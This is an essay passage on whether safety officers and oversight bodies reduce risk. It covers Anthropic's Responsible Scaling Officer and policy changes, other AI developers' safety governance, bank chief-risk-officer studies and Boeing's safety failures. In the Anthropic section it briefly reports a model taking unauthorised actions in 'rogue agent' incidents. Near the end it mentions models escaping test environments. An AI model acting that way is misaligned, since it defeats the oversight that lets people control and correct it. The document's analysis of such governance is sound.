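### The officer's other job

Kaplan was chief science officer when he took the post, and Sam McCandlish had held it before him while chief technology officer. Anthropic also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy, so it evidently didn't expect Kaplan to do all the work alone.

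Being a co-founder gives Kaplan much more standing as RSO than the policy does. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely through a special class of shares. A co-founder who refuses to sign a Risk Report is hard to ignore and probably very hard to fire. An ordinary employee with the same written powers would have less influence, so Kaplan's time in the post is a poor guide to what a successor could achieve.

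Being a co-founder also gives the RSO more to lose, because a co-founder's fortune depends heavily on the value of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). As with any executive who runs both research and safety, outsiders may never learn of a conflict between Kaplan's two jobs.

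### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with "ASL-3" safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers (programs that block dangerous questions and answers) and better protection against theft of the model. The main worry was that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that dangerous. In one trial, people with the model's help did about two and a half times as well at planning how to acquire a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the danger, as it had for earlier models. Kaplan told TIME much the same and said Anthropic preferred to err on the side of caution.

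This is the best evidence that an RSO took part in a decision to be more careful. The policy then in force required the chief executive and the RSO to decide whether a model was safely below a threshold, so Kaplan must have approved the result. He also defended it under his own name. None of the senior safety staff at OpenAI is as clearly connected to a particular precaution.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer took part in the decision but may not have changed its outcome. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Once the testers could not make that case for Opus 4, the rule pointed to stricter safeguards, whoever held the post. By then, the safeguards were also a fairly small burden on the company. Anthropic had published plans for them seven months earlier, and it later wrote that it had introduced them "at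 reasonable costs to the operation of the company". If the post mattered, it may have mattered most in those seven months, when somebody had to make sure that engineers built the classifiers in time.

The company also adjusted its rules shortly before it had to meet them. At the end of March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On May 14, eight days before the launch, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned, plausibly, that amateurs were more likely to misuse a poorly guarded model than to steal one, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. However, the RSO both helps propose policy changes and judges whether the company complies with the policy, and in May 2025 Kaplan had both tasks within about a week.

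### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reaffirmed a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment and replaced the implied promise to pause with Risk Reports and a list of public goals. It kept its existing safeguards but turned the most demanding security standards into recommendations for the whole industry.

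Kaplan supported the change. He told TIME that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. GovAI says Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, led the drafting. As RSO, Kaplan was probably one of the two people who formally submitted the new version to the board. Amodei and the board approved it unanimously.

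The old rule would have been very useful to an RSO who wanted to stop a training run. Sceptics can therefore point out that the officer responsible for enforcing it helped to remove it. GovAI's researchers began with a similar worry but became more favourable as they studied the new text. They think Anthropic would probably never have paused under the old rule anyway. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have had such serious consequences.

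Later events give that argument some support. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automating AI research, which involves a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on "what we expect from future models". The day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Under the new policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to work on security, monitoring and alignment, but not to stop. Anthropic may have found it easier to be candid because the consequences were so limited. It was also about to sell shares, and its lawyers would have had their own reasons to want a full disclosure. The policy leaves such judgement calls to the RSO, but the wording Zinner quotes does not identify who made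 this one.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic interrupted its training twice in the second half of 2026. In the summer it paused work on unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it had reported in late July. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of them. Most companies would probably stop to investigate after such incidents, so the summer pause is weak evidence of the RSO's influence.

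The second interruption is more interesting because no incident preceded it. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up about half of its lead.

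No written rule seems to have forced the decision either. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay development when three conditions hold: it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model; it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon; and it has no strong argument that the danger is contained. With rivals a few months behind, the second condition would be hard to meet. In August OpenAI paused work on Astra under a threshold it had written years before. In February Anthropic had removed its own promise to pause, but it stopped anyway. A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own.

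So the delay probably resulted more from somebody's judgement than from the policy, but it is not clear whose. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard, and the passage names nobody else. The RSO's duties include approving decisions about developing models, so the officer presumably agreed. If Kaplan was still the RSO, he would also have had to rearrange the research schedule as chief science officer. One reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which falls within both of Kaplan's jobs.

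Amodei may not have needed persuading. He had been calling for the industry to slow down since September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes slowing down as part of the company's mission. A safety executive has little chance to change the mind of a chief executive who already agrees, so the role would matter more under a successor who disagreed.

Amodei also wants a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, Ortutay reports. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would also bind competitors. An RSO who wanted to halt a training run could then cite the law.

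### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind relies on committees more than on a single officer, chiefly Shane Legg's AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, which chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chairs. Under the February 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, testers look for early signs that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. If they find them, the company draws up a response plan. One or more bodies, such as these councils or a compliance council at Google, then review and approve the plan. The framework doesn't specify which would prevail if they disagreed.

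In August 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems. Google's testers had found that the model knew enough about some aspects of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to reach the early-warning level. Google had not confirmed that the model was dangerous, but it added safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had made a very similar decision ten weeks earlier, and both decisions have the same limitation as evidence. Google's shows that a test result led to a precaution, but not that Legg or Ibrahim had to argue for it.

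Google was less careful about reporting. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without publishing a safety report, then released a short one about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release had been experimental, although the public could already use the model. If the councils had insisted on a published report before any public access, Google would have had to delay the release.

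### Microsoft

Microsoft's best-known case is a 2022 test of a new version of Bing on users in India, which it ran without prior review by the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that some OpenAI employees believed the test had included an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the test had used OpenAI's models. He later confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4, and said that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them later.

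Approval after a test comes too late to protect the people in it. The board could do nothing about a trial it didn't know of, and Kokotajlo said it did nothing to stop the wider release after it found out. Keach Hagey reports that OpenAI's directors heard of the breach from an employee, even though they had just spent hours in a meeting with Altman. When Microsoft released the new Bing more widely in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist, and the company quickly limited the length of conversations. An earlier review might have caught these problems, since users in India had already complained of odd behaviour.

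Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff send senior executives the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, along with a recommendation. Those executives or their delegates make the decision, as management does at OpenAI. Microsoft has committed to pause if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

Microsoft's responsible AI staff have had more visible success with less contested products. In June 2022 Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, announced that it would retire existing facial analysis features that purported to infer people's emotions, gender or age. Crampton was in charge of the relevant standard and explained the decision. But these features were a small part of Microsoft's business. The new Bing was its main chance to challenge Google in search, so it was probably a better test of how much a safety body can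 achieve when the stakes are high.

### Meta

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, Meta is supposed to stop developing it. If the model would only make a catastrophe significantly easier to cause, Meta is supposed to keep it inside the company until safeguards reduce the risk. A leadership team decides whether to release the model, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards.

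The most revealing evidence about Meta's safety executives concerns a different danger, sexual conversations between chatbots and minors. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against the company. Two years earlier Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, had written that it would not be defensible to offer adults romantic chatbots that played characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. According to a message from the following month, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, also thought that adults should not have such chatbots.

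Zuckerberg was less receptive to letting parents switch the chatbots off. One employee wrote in March 2024 that staff had pushed hard for such controls, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused and said this was Zuckerberg's decision. Meta responded that the attorney general had selected documents to give a misleading picture.

These messages are much closer to the evidence outsiders need than anything known about Anthropic. They are dated, name the people who objected, and record what the chief executive reportedly wanted. They also suggest that a safety executive can win an argument about one feature and safety staff can lose another about the same product within weeks. The first objection may have succeeded because Zuckerberg already agreed with it. Parental controls would have affected far more users, but Meta didn't announce them until October 2025, about a year and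 a half after the refusal and after months of public criticism.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. An independent safety officer with a veto would not have prevented this if that officer had also found the standards acceptable.

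### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, adopted a risk management framework in August 2025, three months after its own deadline. The company planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks. This is closer to leaving safety with the builders than to having one safety executive.

In mid-January 2026, xAI made its best-known safety decision when it blocked its Grok chatbot from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Around the start of the year, people had used Grok to create sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. CNN reported that Musk had complained to staff shortly before this about the restrictions on Grok's image generator, and that three people who worked on safety, including the head of product safety, had recently left, though it did not establish why. By the time xAI acted, Indonesia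 and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations, so outside pressure explains the change better than any advice from a safety executive.

In February a former employee told The Verge that xAI's safety organisation was dead. Musk replied that safety was everybody's job there, and that separate safety departments were fake and existed to reassure outsiders. His reply combined the sceptics' view of safety posts with the argument that the people who build AI should be responsible for its safety. But that argument depends on builders having the authority and incentive to be careful, and Musk, who had the most authority at xAI, had been asking for fewer restrictions.

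## Do such posts reduce risk where the effect has been measured?

The best statistics on this question come from banks, because hundreds publish detailed accounts, many have a chief risk officer (CRO), and all went through the same crisis in 2007 and 2008. Banks whose CROs had high rank and pay, and whose directors paid close attention to risk, tended to lose less. But having a CRO did not in itself make banks measurably safer, even when the law required one. In one study, banks with CROs held more of the riskiest contracts.

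### Why simple comparisons mislead

Suppose 50 of 100 banks are cautious and lose 4% on a bad day, while the other 50 are bold and lose 6%. Risk officers make no difference to losses in either group. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones appoint a strong officer, banks with strong officers lose 4.4% on average and the rest lose 5.6%. Strong officers seem to cut losses by about a fifth, but the gap exists only because more of the cautious banks appointed them.

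The error can also go the other way. A bank that plans to triple its trading may hire a strong officer because it expects trouble. This is reverse causation, because the risk led to the appointment, and it can make a useful officer look useless or even harmful. A good study has to account for both possibilities.

### How to score a risk officer

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) is a study of 72 large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the country's banking assets. For each year from 1994 to 2009, it combines six features of each company's risk management into an index. The table has two invented banks as examples.

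| Feature | Invented weight | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a CRO | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| CRO is an executive officer | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| CRO is among the five best-paid executives | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| CRO's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| An independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk committee meets more often than average | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
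| Score (each value times its weight, added up) | | 1.16 | 0.30 |

Both banks have a CRO, but Bank A's score is almost four times as high. Companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives. If the CRO was not one of them, Ellul and Yerramilli took the fifth executive's pay as a percentage of the chief executive's and subtracted one percentage point. Bank B therefore scores 0.24 if its fifth-best-paid executive earns 25% of the chief executive's pay.

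The real weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation among banks. If banks that give the CRO a high rank also tend to pay the CRO well, both features get large weights. This avoids arguments about which feature matters most, but the weights reflect how banks differ rather than what makes them safe.

Averaged over 2005 and 2006, the actual scores included 1.27 for Wells Fargo, 1.18 for JPMorgan Chase, 0.48 for Citigroup and 0.14 for Corus Bankshares, a Chicago lender that failed in 2009.

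### What the scores predicted

Ellul and Yerramilli focused mainly on tail risk, defined as a bank's average share price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or roughly 13 days. A bank that scored one standard deviation higher (0.28 points, slightly less than the gap between Citigroup and Bank of America) had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. That is a modest difference, equivalent to cutting the average loss on those days from 4.7% to about 4.4%. In the crisis years, the same difference in score went with 10.6% lower tail risk, and banks with high scores beforehand also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

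Banks' existing caution might explain all of this, and one of Ellul and Yerramilli's findings strengthens that suspicion. Banks that lost heavily in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Some banks seem to have a lasting appetite for risk that affects both whom they appoint and what they buy.

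To remove such lasting differences, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, and the effect grew to 13.2%. But this method can't account for changes in a bank's attitude to risk. A new chief executive might sell the riskiest assets and promote the CRO in the same month, and the method would attribute the resulting drop in risk to the promotion.

They therefore tried to isolate changes in risk management that did not come from a bank's own attitude to risk. Many banks strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. For each bank, Ellul and Yerramilli used the average improvement among *other* banks of similar size to predict the bank's own later score. The prediction should reflect what similar banks were doing rather than the bank's own caution. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk, though the result was only weakly significant. The method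 also fails if similar banks had something else in common, such as stricter supervisors. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole relationship, but acknowledged that separating the effect of risk management from that of risk appetite is very difficult.

The index also combines the officer's standing with the board's oversight. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated them, the lower tail risk and smaller share of bad loans in the crisis were linked mainly to better board oversight, while the CRO's relative pay mattered more for profits. Over the longer period, banks with higher relative CRO pay had lower tail risk than other banks, but neither pay nor oversight had a significant effect on its own when they compared each bank with itself over time. This research is better evidence for combining a powerful risk officer with an attentive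 board than for a powerful officer alone, although people often cite it for the latter.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether a bank's performance depended on whom its chief risk officer (CRO) reported to. They compared how 372 banks were run in 2006 with the banks' share returns and return on equity from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Banks whose CRO reported to the board did significantly better than the others, and banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the study's other measures of risk management were not significantly related to performance.

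This fits the argument for giving a safety executive direct access to directors. The reporting lines were recorded before the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused them. Aebi and colleagues also controlled for board size, the share of independent directors and the chief executive's shareholding. But the reporting lines were not assigned at random, and a board that wants to hear from the CRO directly is probably more careful in other ways. Only 49 of the 372 banks had a CRO on the executive board, so the comparison probably rests on a few dozen banks.

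They also measured shareholder returns, which differ from risk. They point out that a strong CRO may make a bank look worse in good years by keeping it out of profitable but dangerous business. A study of 2004 to 2006 might have found that CROs who reported to the board lowered their banks' returns.

The board's written limits may also matter. *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, found that companies whose boards adopted "risk appetite" practices performed better, and that these practices were associated with tail risk. A risk appetite statement sets in advance how much risk the bank may take, much as an AI developer's safety framework does for dangerous capabilities.

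### Banks that appointed a CRO and took more risk

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found a much less favourable result. It examined how the 157 largest US banks used derivatives from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a loan. According to a University of Toronto account, banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, including credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps, but not more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

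Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest two reasons. The first is that the officers had their own professional agenda. Risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s and began to present themselves as able to raise profits. They aimed for the highest return for a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives looked like a good way to get it. The second is "organizational licensing", in which trading-desk managers police themselves less once someone else is officially in charge of risk. Sceptics of safety posts worry about this kind of false reassurance.

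Reverse causation is a serious problem here, since a bank that plans to trade more derivatives has an obvious reason to hire a CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk management. Two things suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Many banks created the post in response to new regulations in the early 2000s, so trading plans were not their only motive. And a bank that was simply expanding its trading might have bought more futures and forwards too, not just credit derivatives. But a bank that specifically wanted to enter the credit derivatives market would also have wanted an expert, which would have produced the same pattern.

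Pernell also raised a puzzle about Canada, where many banks appointed CROs before the crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives. Perhaps Canadian officers had different aims, or chief executives and investors kept them under better control. In either case, the effect of the post would depend heavily on what the company expects from it.

### When the law required the post

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created conditions closer to an experiment. It required listed US banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer by January 2015, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee of directors by that July. Banks that had resisted creating such posts now had to, so their own caution could not be the reason they did.

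*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared these banks with others that already met the requirements in 2010. For example, if daily swings in share prices fell from 3% to 2% at the banks that had to change, and from 2.8% to 1.8% at the others, risk would have dropped by about a third at the banks that had to change. But none of the drop would be attributed to the new posts, because both groups fell by one percentage point. Something that affected both groups, such as the end of the crisis or another part of the law, would be a better explanation.

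Bank risk fell after the Dodd-Frank Act passed, but the new risk officers and committees did not seem to be the reason. The 2019 version of the study covered 94 banks up to 2015 and found weak evidence that chief risk officers had increased risk. The published version extended the data to 2018. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports the results of 120 versions of the analysis, with different measures and comparison groups. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of them, significantly higher in 14%, and not significantly different in 83%. Even if the posts had no effect, a few percent of such tests would appear to show a reduction by chance. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance, but the tests are far from independent because they reuse the same banks.

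This is the best study for separating cause from coincidence, but it provides less evidence about CROs than about committees. The study also compared banks just above and just below the size thresholds, assuming they were otherwise alike. This worked for committees, but too few banks were close to the $50 billion threshold to make the same comparison for CROs.

It also tests whether requiring banks to appoint a CRO reduces risk, which is a narrower question than whether CROs work. A bank that appoints one only because it must is the most likely to give the officer little power. On average, banks used the word "risk" 170 times in their annual reports for 2005 and 322 times in those for 2015. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that the law may have made banks look at risk more closely, but a sceptic would see decoupling, with banks talking more about risk without changing what they do.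 Compulsion is unlikely to be the only problem. Hines and Peters, in a 2015 study that Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite, concluded that the risk committees banks had formed voluntarily had a largely symbolic effect.

### Can the results be reconciled?

| Study | Banks and years | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 US bank holding companies, 1995–2010 | Stronger and weaker risk management | Tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower for each standard deviation of strength |
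| Aebi and colleagues | 372 banks, 2007–2008 | CRO reports to the board or to the chief executive | Better returns with the board, worse with the chief executive |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | 157 US banks, 1995–2010 | With and without a CRO | More of the riskiest derivatives with a CRO |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 US banks, 2005–2015, later extended to 2018 | Banks that had to create the posts and banks that already had them | No significant effect on risk |

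Such posts have mostly reduced risk where the effect has been measured. The two favourable studies measured how much standing the officer had, whom the officer reported to, or how actively directors oversaw risk. The other two measured whether the post existed. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so having the post could no longer explain why some did better than others. Balasubramanyan and colleagues say their findings complement Ellul and Yerramilli's for much the same reason.

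The studies also measured different kinds of risk. A bank can hold more derivatives and still have smaller losses on its worst days if the contracts offset each other. In a 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with strong risk management traded fewer derivatives, which would have contradicted Pernell, Jung and Dobbin. In the later version, which controlled more fully for bank size, the link between risk management and derivatives trading was no longer significant.

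But according to Pernell, banks had given the new CROs much more power, so weakness can't explain why derivatives increased. A powerful officer who aims to maximise returns may lead a company to take more risk, and an officer's rank and salary don't show what that officer aims to do.

Dobbin also co-wrote the 2006 study in which putting somebody in charge of workplace diversity did more to increase it than training did. The study followed the same workplaces over many years, which rules out lasting differences in commitment as the explanation, but not a sudden increase in commitment. The result may differ from the one for banks because diversity staff were supposed to raise the number that the researchers measured, while the CROs were pursuing profit as well as safety.

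Individual cases can support either side. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) noted that JPMorgan had both a CRO and a risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy that year. JPMorgan had the fifth-highest score of the 72 banks before the crisis. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no CRO for much of 2022, as Banking Dive reported. The vacancy may have contributed to the failure or may have been another symptom of careless management.

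### What carries over to AI companies

Nobody can repeat these studies on AI developers yet. Suppose six companies are comparable and three of them have a strong safety executive. The most convincing possible result would be that those three had the three best safety records, but this would happen by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six.

Disasters are also too rare for counting them to show whether safety executives help. If each company had a 2% chance of a catastrophe every year, and a good safety executive halved it, there would still be about a 40% chance that none of the six had suffered one after ten years. Researchers have more to measure at banks, whose shares have a bad day every few weeks. Share prices are less useful for AI companies, even listed ones such as Google's parent company, Alphabet, because they mainly measure losses to investors.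 If a model helped somebody release a pathogen, most of the harm would fall on people who owned no shares. Researchers would learn more from smaller events, such as how often models escape their test environments and how quickly staff stop them.

AI has no long record of losses, so an AI safety executive also has to argue from much less evidence than a CRO who can show how similar loans performed in the last three recessions. The executive's standing is probably more important as a result, because they can settle fewer arguments with data.

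The bank results are still a useful guide to what to look for. A company's announcement of a new head of safety should count for little on its own. It is more informative to know whether the board's safety committee meets often, includes people who understand the models, and hears directly from the safety executive. A law that only required every AI developer to appoint a safety officer would probably achieve as little as the equivalent requirement did for banks.

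Outsiders should also ask what else the company expects of the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli defined a CRO as someone exclusively in charge of managing risk across the company. Jared Kaplan, who was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became its Responsible Scaling Officer, would not strictly fit that definition, and neither would OpenAI's vice president of research and safety. An executive whose job is to release models both quickly and safely has a goal rather like that of the CROs who favoured derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli also excluded shares and options when measuring a CRO's pay, because an officer with a lot of them might have less reason to restrain risky behaviour. Senior staff at AI developers often hold a great deal of company stock.

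None of the studies measured whether the CRO could block a trade, so they are least helpful on stop authority. A CRO could be one of the five best-paid people at a bank, report to the board and still only have the power to advise. Ellul and Yerramilli mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to alert senior managers to the dangers of subprime loans before the crisis but had no power to restrain those managers.

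## Aviation and spaceflight: safety officers beside the production line

Aviation and spaceflight have no statistics like those on banks, but unusually detailed public investigations by outsiders show what safety staff knew before an accident and whom they told. Aviation regulators have also had to specify who advises on safety and who is accountable for it.

### The adviser and the person responsible

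The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airlines and aircraft, requires airlines to have a full-time director of safety with suitable training and experience. The rule, eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, applies mainly to scheduled airlines. An airline must tell the FAA within ten days if the post becomes vacant. But the rule gives the director no particular powers. Each airline describes the post's duties and authority in its own manual, so one could let its director ground an aircraft while another lets the director do little more than write memos.

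The accountable executive ought to be reading those memos. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) defines this executive as the person who has final authority over the certified operations, controls the money and staff they need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. The accountable executive must make sure the company has a working safety management system, meaning formal procedures for finding hazards, deciding which risks are acceptable and checking that the precautions work. The executive appoints managers who run the system and regularly report on what needs improving.

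Safety managers therefore advise the accountable executive, who makes the decisions. The company must specify which levels of management may accept a risk, but these need not include the safety managers. This is close to the view that the people who control the work should be responsible for safety, but the law also requires someone to keep the executive informed. This makes it hard for the executive to claim ignorance after an accident.

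The FAA seems to consider the accountable executive more essential than the safety manager. Charter operators must have an accountable executive, but *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135 of this chapter*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists their compulsory posts as director of operations, chief pilot and director of maintenance. Even a business whose only pilot does everything needs an accountable executive, presumably the pilot, though the FAA exempts it from appointing safety managers.

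A 2015 rule requires airlines to run safety management systems. A 2024 rule extended the requirement to manufacturers such as Boeing, which had to submit a plan by November 2024 and have until May 2027 to carry it out. Manufacturers must also have a confidential system for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. A company that both designs and builds an aircraft must send the FAA a summary of those reports every six months.

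### Boeing's safety officer and the missing bolts

Boeing had adopted much of this structure before the law required it. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The board then set up a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee and put all the company's engineers under the chief engineer. In 2021 Boeing appointed its first chief aerospace safety officer, Michael Delaney, who also reported to the chief engineer. Delaney had led digital transformation at the commercial aircraft business, according to AVweb's *Boeing Names First Chief Aerospace Safety Officer*.

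Boeing's safety officer's organisation includes more than 1,000 employees who inspect aircraft and approve designs on behalf of the FAA, which delegates much of its certification work to them. While they do this work, they must act independently of Boeing, even though it pays them. In 2021 Boeing separated the administration of this group from its design engineers and business units.

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9, about six minutes after the Alaska Airlines flight left Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Four bolts that should have held the panel in place had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. The previous September, Boeing staff had opened the panel for a repair to the rivets next to it, and staff closed it the next day without putting the bolts back. Nobody made the required record of the removal,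 so no inspector knew to check the panel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), describes a weakness that Boeing had known about for years. The instruction for removing parts was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases in which it applied. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in ten years. Between January 2019 and April 2024, employees filed 35 reports about it through Speak Up, the company's internal reporting system. In June 2023, three months before its staff opened the panel, Boeing began a formal risk review of part removals. The review was still unfinished when the panel blew out.

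Senior managers knew that the instruction caused trouble, and the safety system had picked the right subject for a review. Boeing lacked a working solution, or somebody willing to restrict removals until it had one. A safety officer with stop authority could have imposed that restriction, but might well have seen a long-standing paperwork problem rather than an emergency. On the day workers closed the panel, stop authority could have helped only if the person holding it knew about the bolts.

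The safety programme had also barely reached the factory floor. The NTSB interviewed 15 production workers, inspectors, front-line managers and contractors, and none could explain what a safety management system was. Most thought "safety culture" meant avoiding injuries at work. Boeing had planned to extend the system fully to the production line by 2025. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in the board's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that both Boeing and its regulator, the FAA, should have noticed the deficiencies.

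### What employees told the expert panel

Congress had ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety management after the two crashes. The panel began work in March 2023 and published its findings seven weeks after the blowout, which it had not been asked to investigate. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with people at Boeing and the FAA. The Boeing interviewees ranged from line workers to a board member.

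The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel's report, describes a "disconnect" between senior managers and everybody else. Boeing said that it put safety above all other priorities. The panel asked for evidence and found nothing objective in the documents, surveys or interviews that matched the claim. Several of its 27 findings concern independence and fear of retaliation:

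- The reorganisation had made it harder to punish employees who act for the FAA, but managers could still do so through salaries and the ranking that decides who goes on furlough. An engineer's ordinary supervisor, who influenced the engineer's pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.
- Some of these employees said that their managers had treated them differently, or changed their assignments without being asked, after they raised concerns about interference.
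- Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also have to investigate safety reports, including reports from their own part of the company.
- Many employees doubted that Speak Up was really anonymous and preferred to tell their manager. The panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically.
- Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones.

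The last finding is about as clear an example of decoupling as one could ask for.

The panel also calculated how much executives could earn for safety. Product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022, or roughly $40,000 of a $1 million award. Executives had to complete safety training to qualify for a separate long-term award, but completing a course is weak evidence that someone prioritizes safety.

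The panel did not compare Boeing with other manufacturers, and interviews can't establish how common retaliation was. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the employees beforehand, which probably made them more guarded rather than more critical. The accident investigators heard a milder account from the production staff they interviewed. Most were comfortable taking concerns to a manager, and few described the pressure to meet deadlines as excessive, though some feared reprisals. The NTSB prepared a wider survey to settle the matter, but dropped it after a seven-week strike because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions in September 2023.

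The evidence about individual incidents is firmer. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) alleged that Boeing managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on employees who were acting for the agency. The FAA (2025) later reported that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these reviewers to sign off a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the reviewer had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The violations in that case occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, at least two years after Boeing had created the safety officer's post and separated the reviewers from the business units. The reviewer's judgement was evidently independent, but the new structure had not stopped a colleague from pressing the reviewer to ignore it.

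### Boeing by 2026

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), and began tracking whether Boeing carried out the ones addressed to the company. After the blowout, the agency had already limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft per month, and it did not allow 42 until October 2025. Kelly Ortberg became Boeing's chief executive in August 2024. Homendy credited him with many safety improvements but said more remained to be done, OPB (2025) reported.

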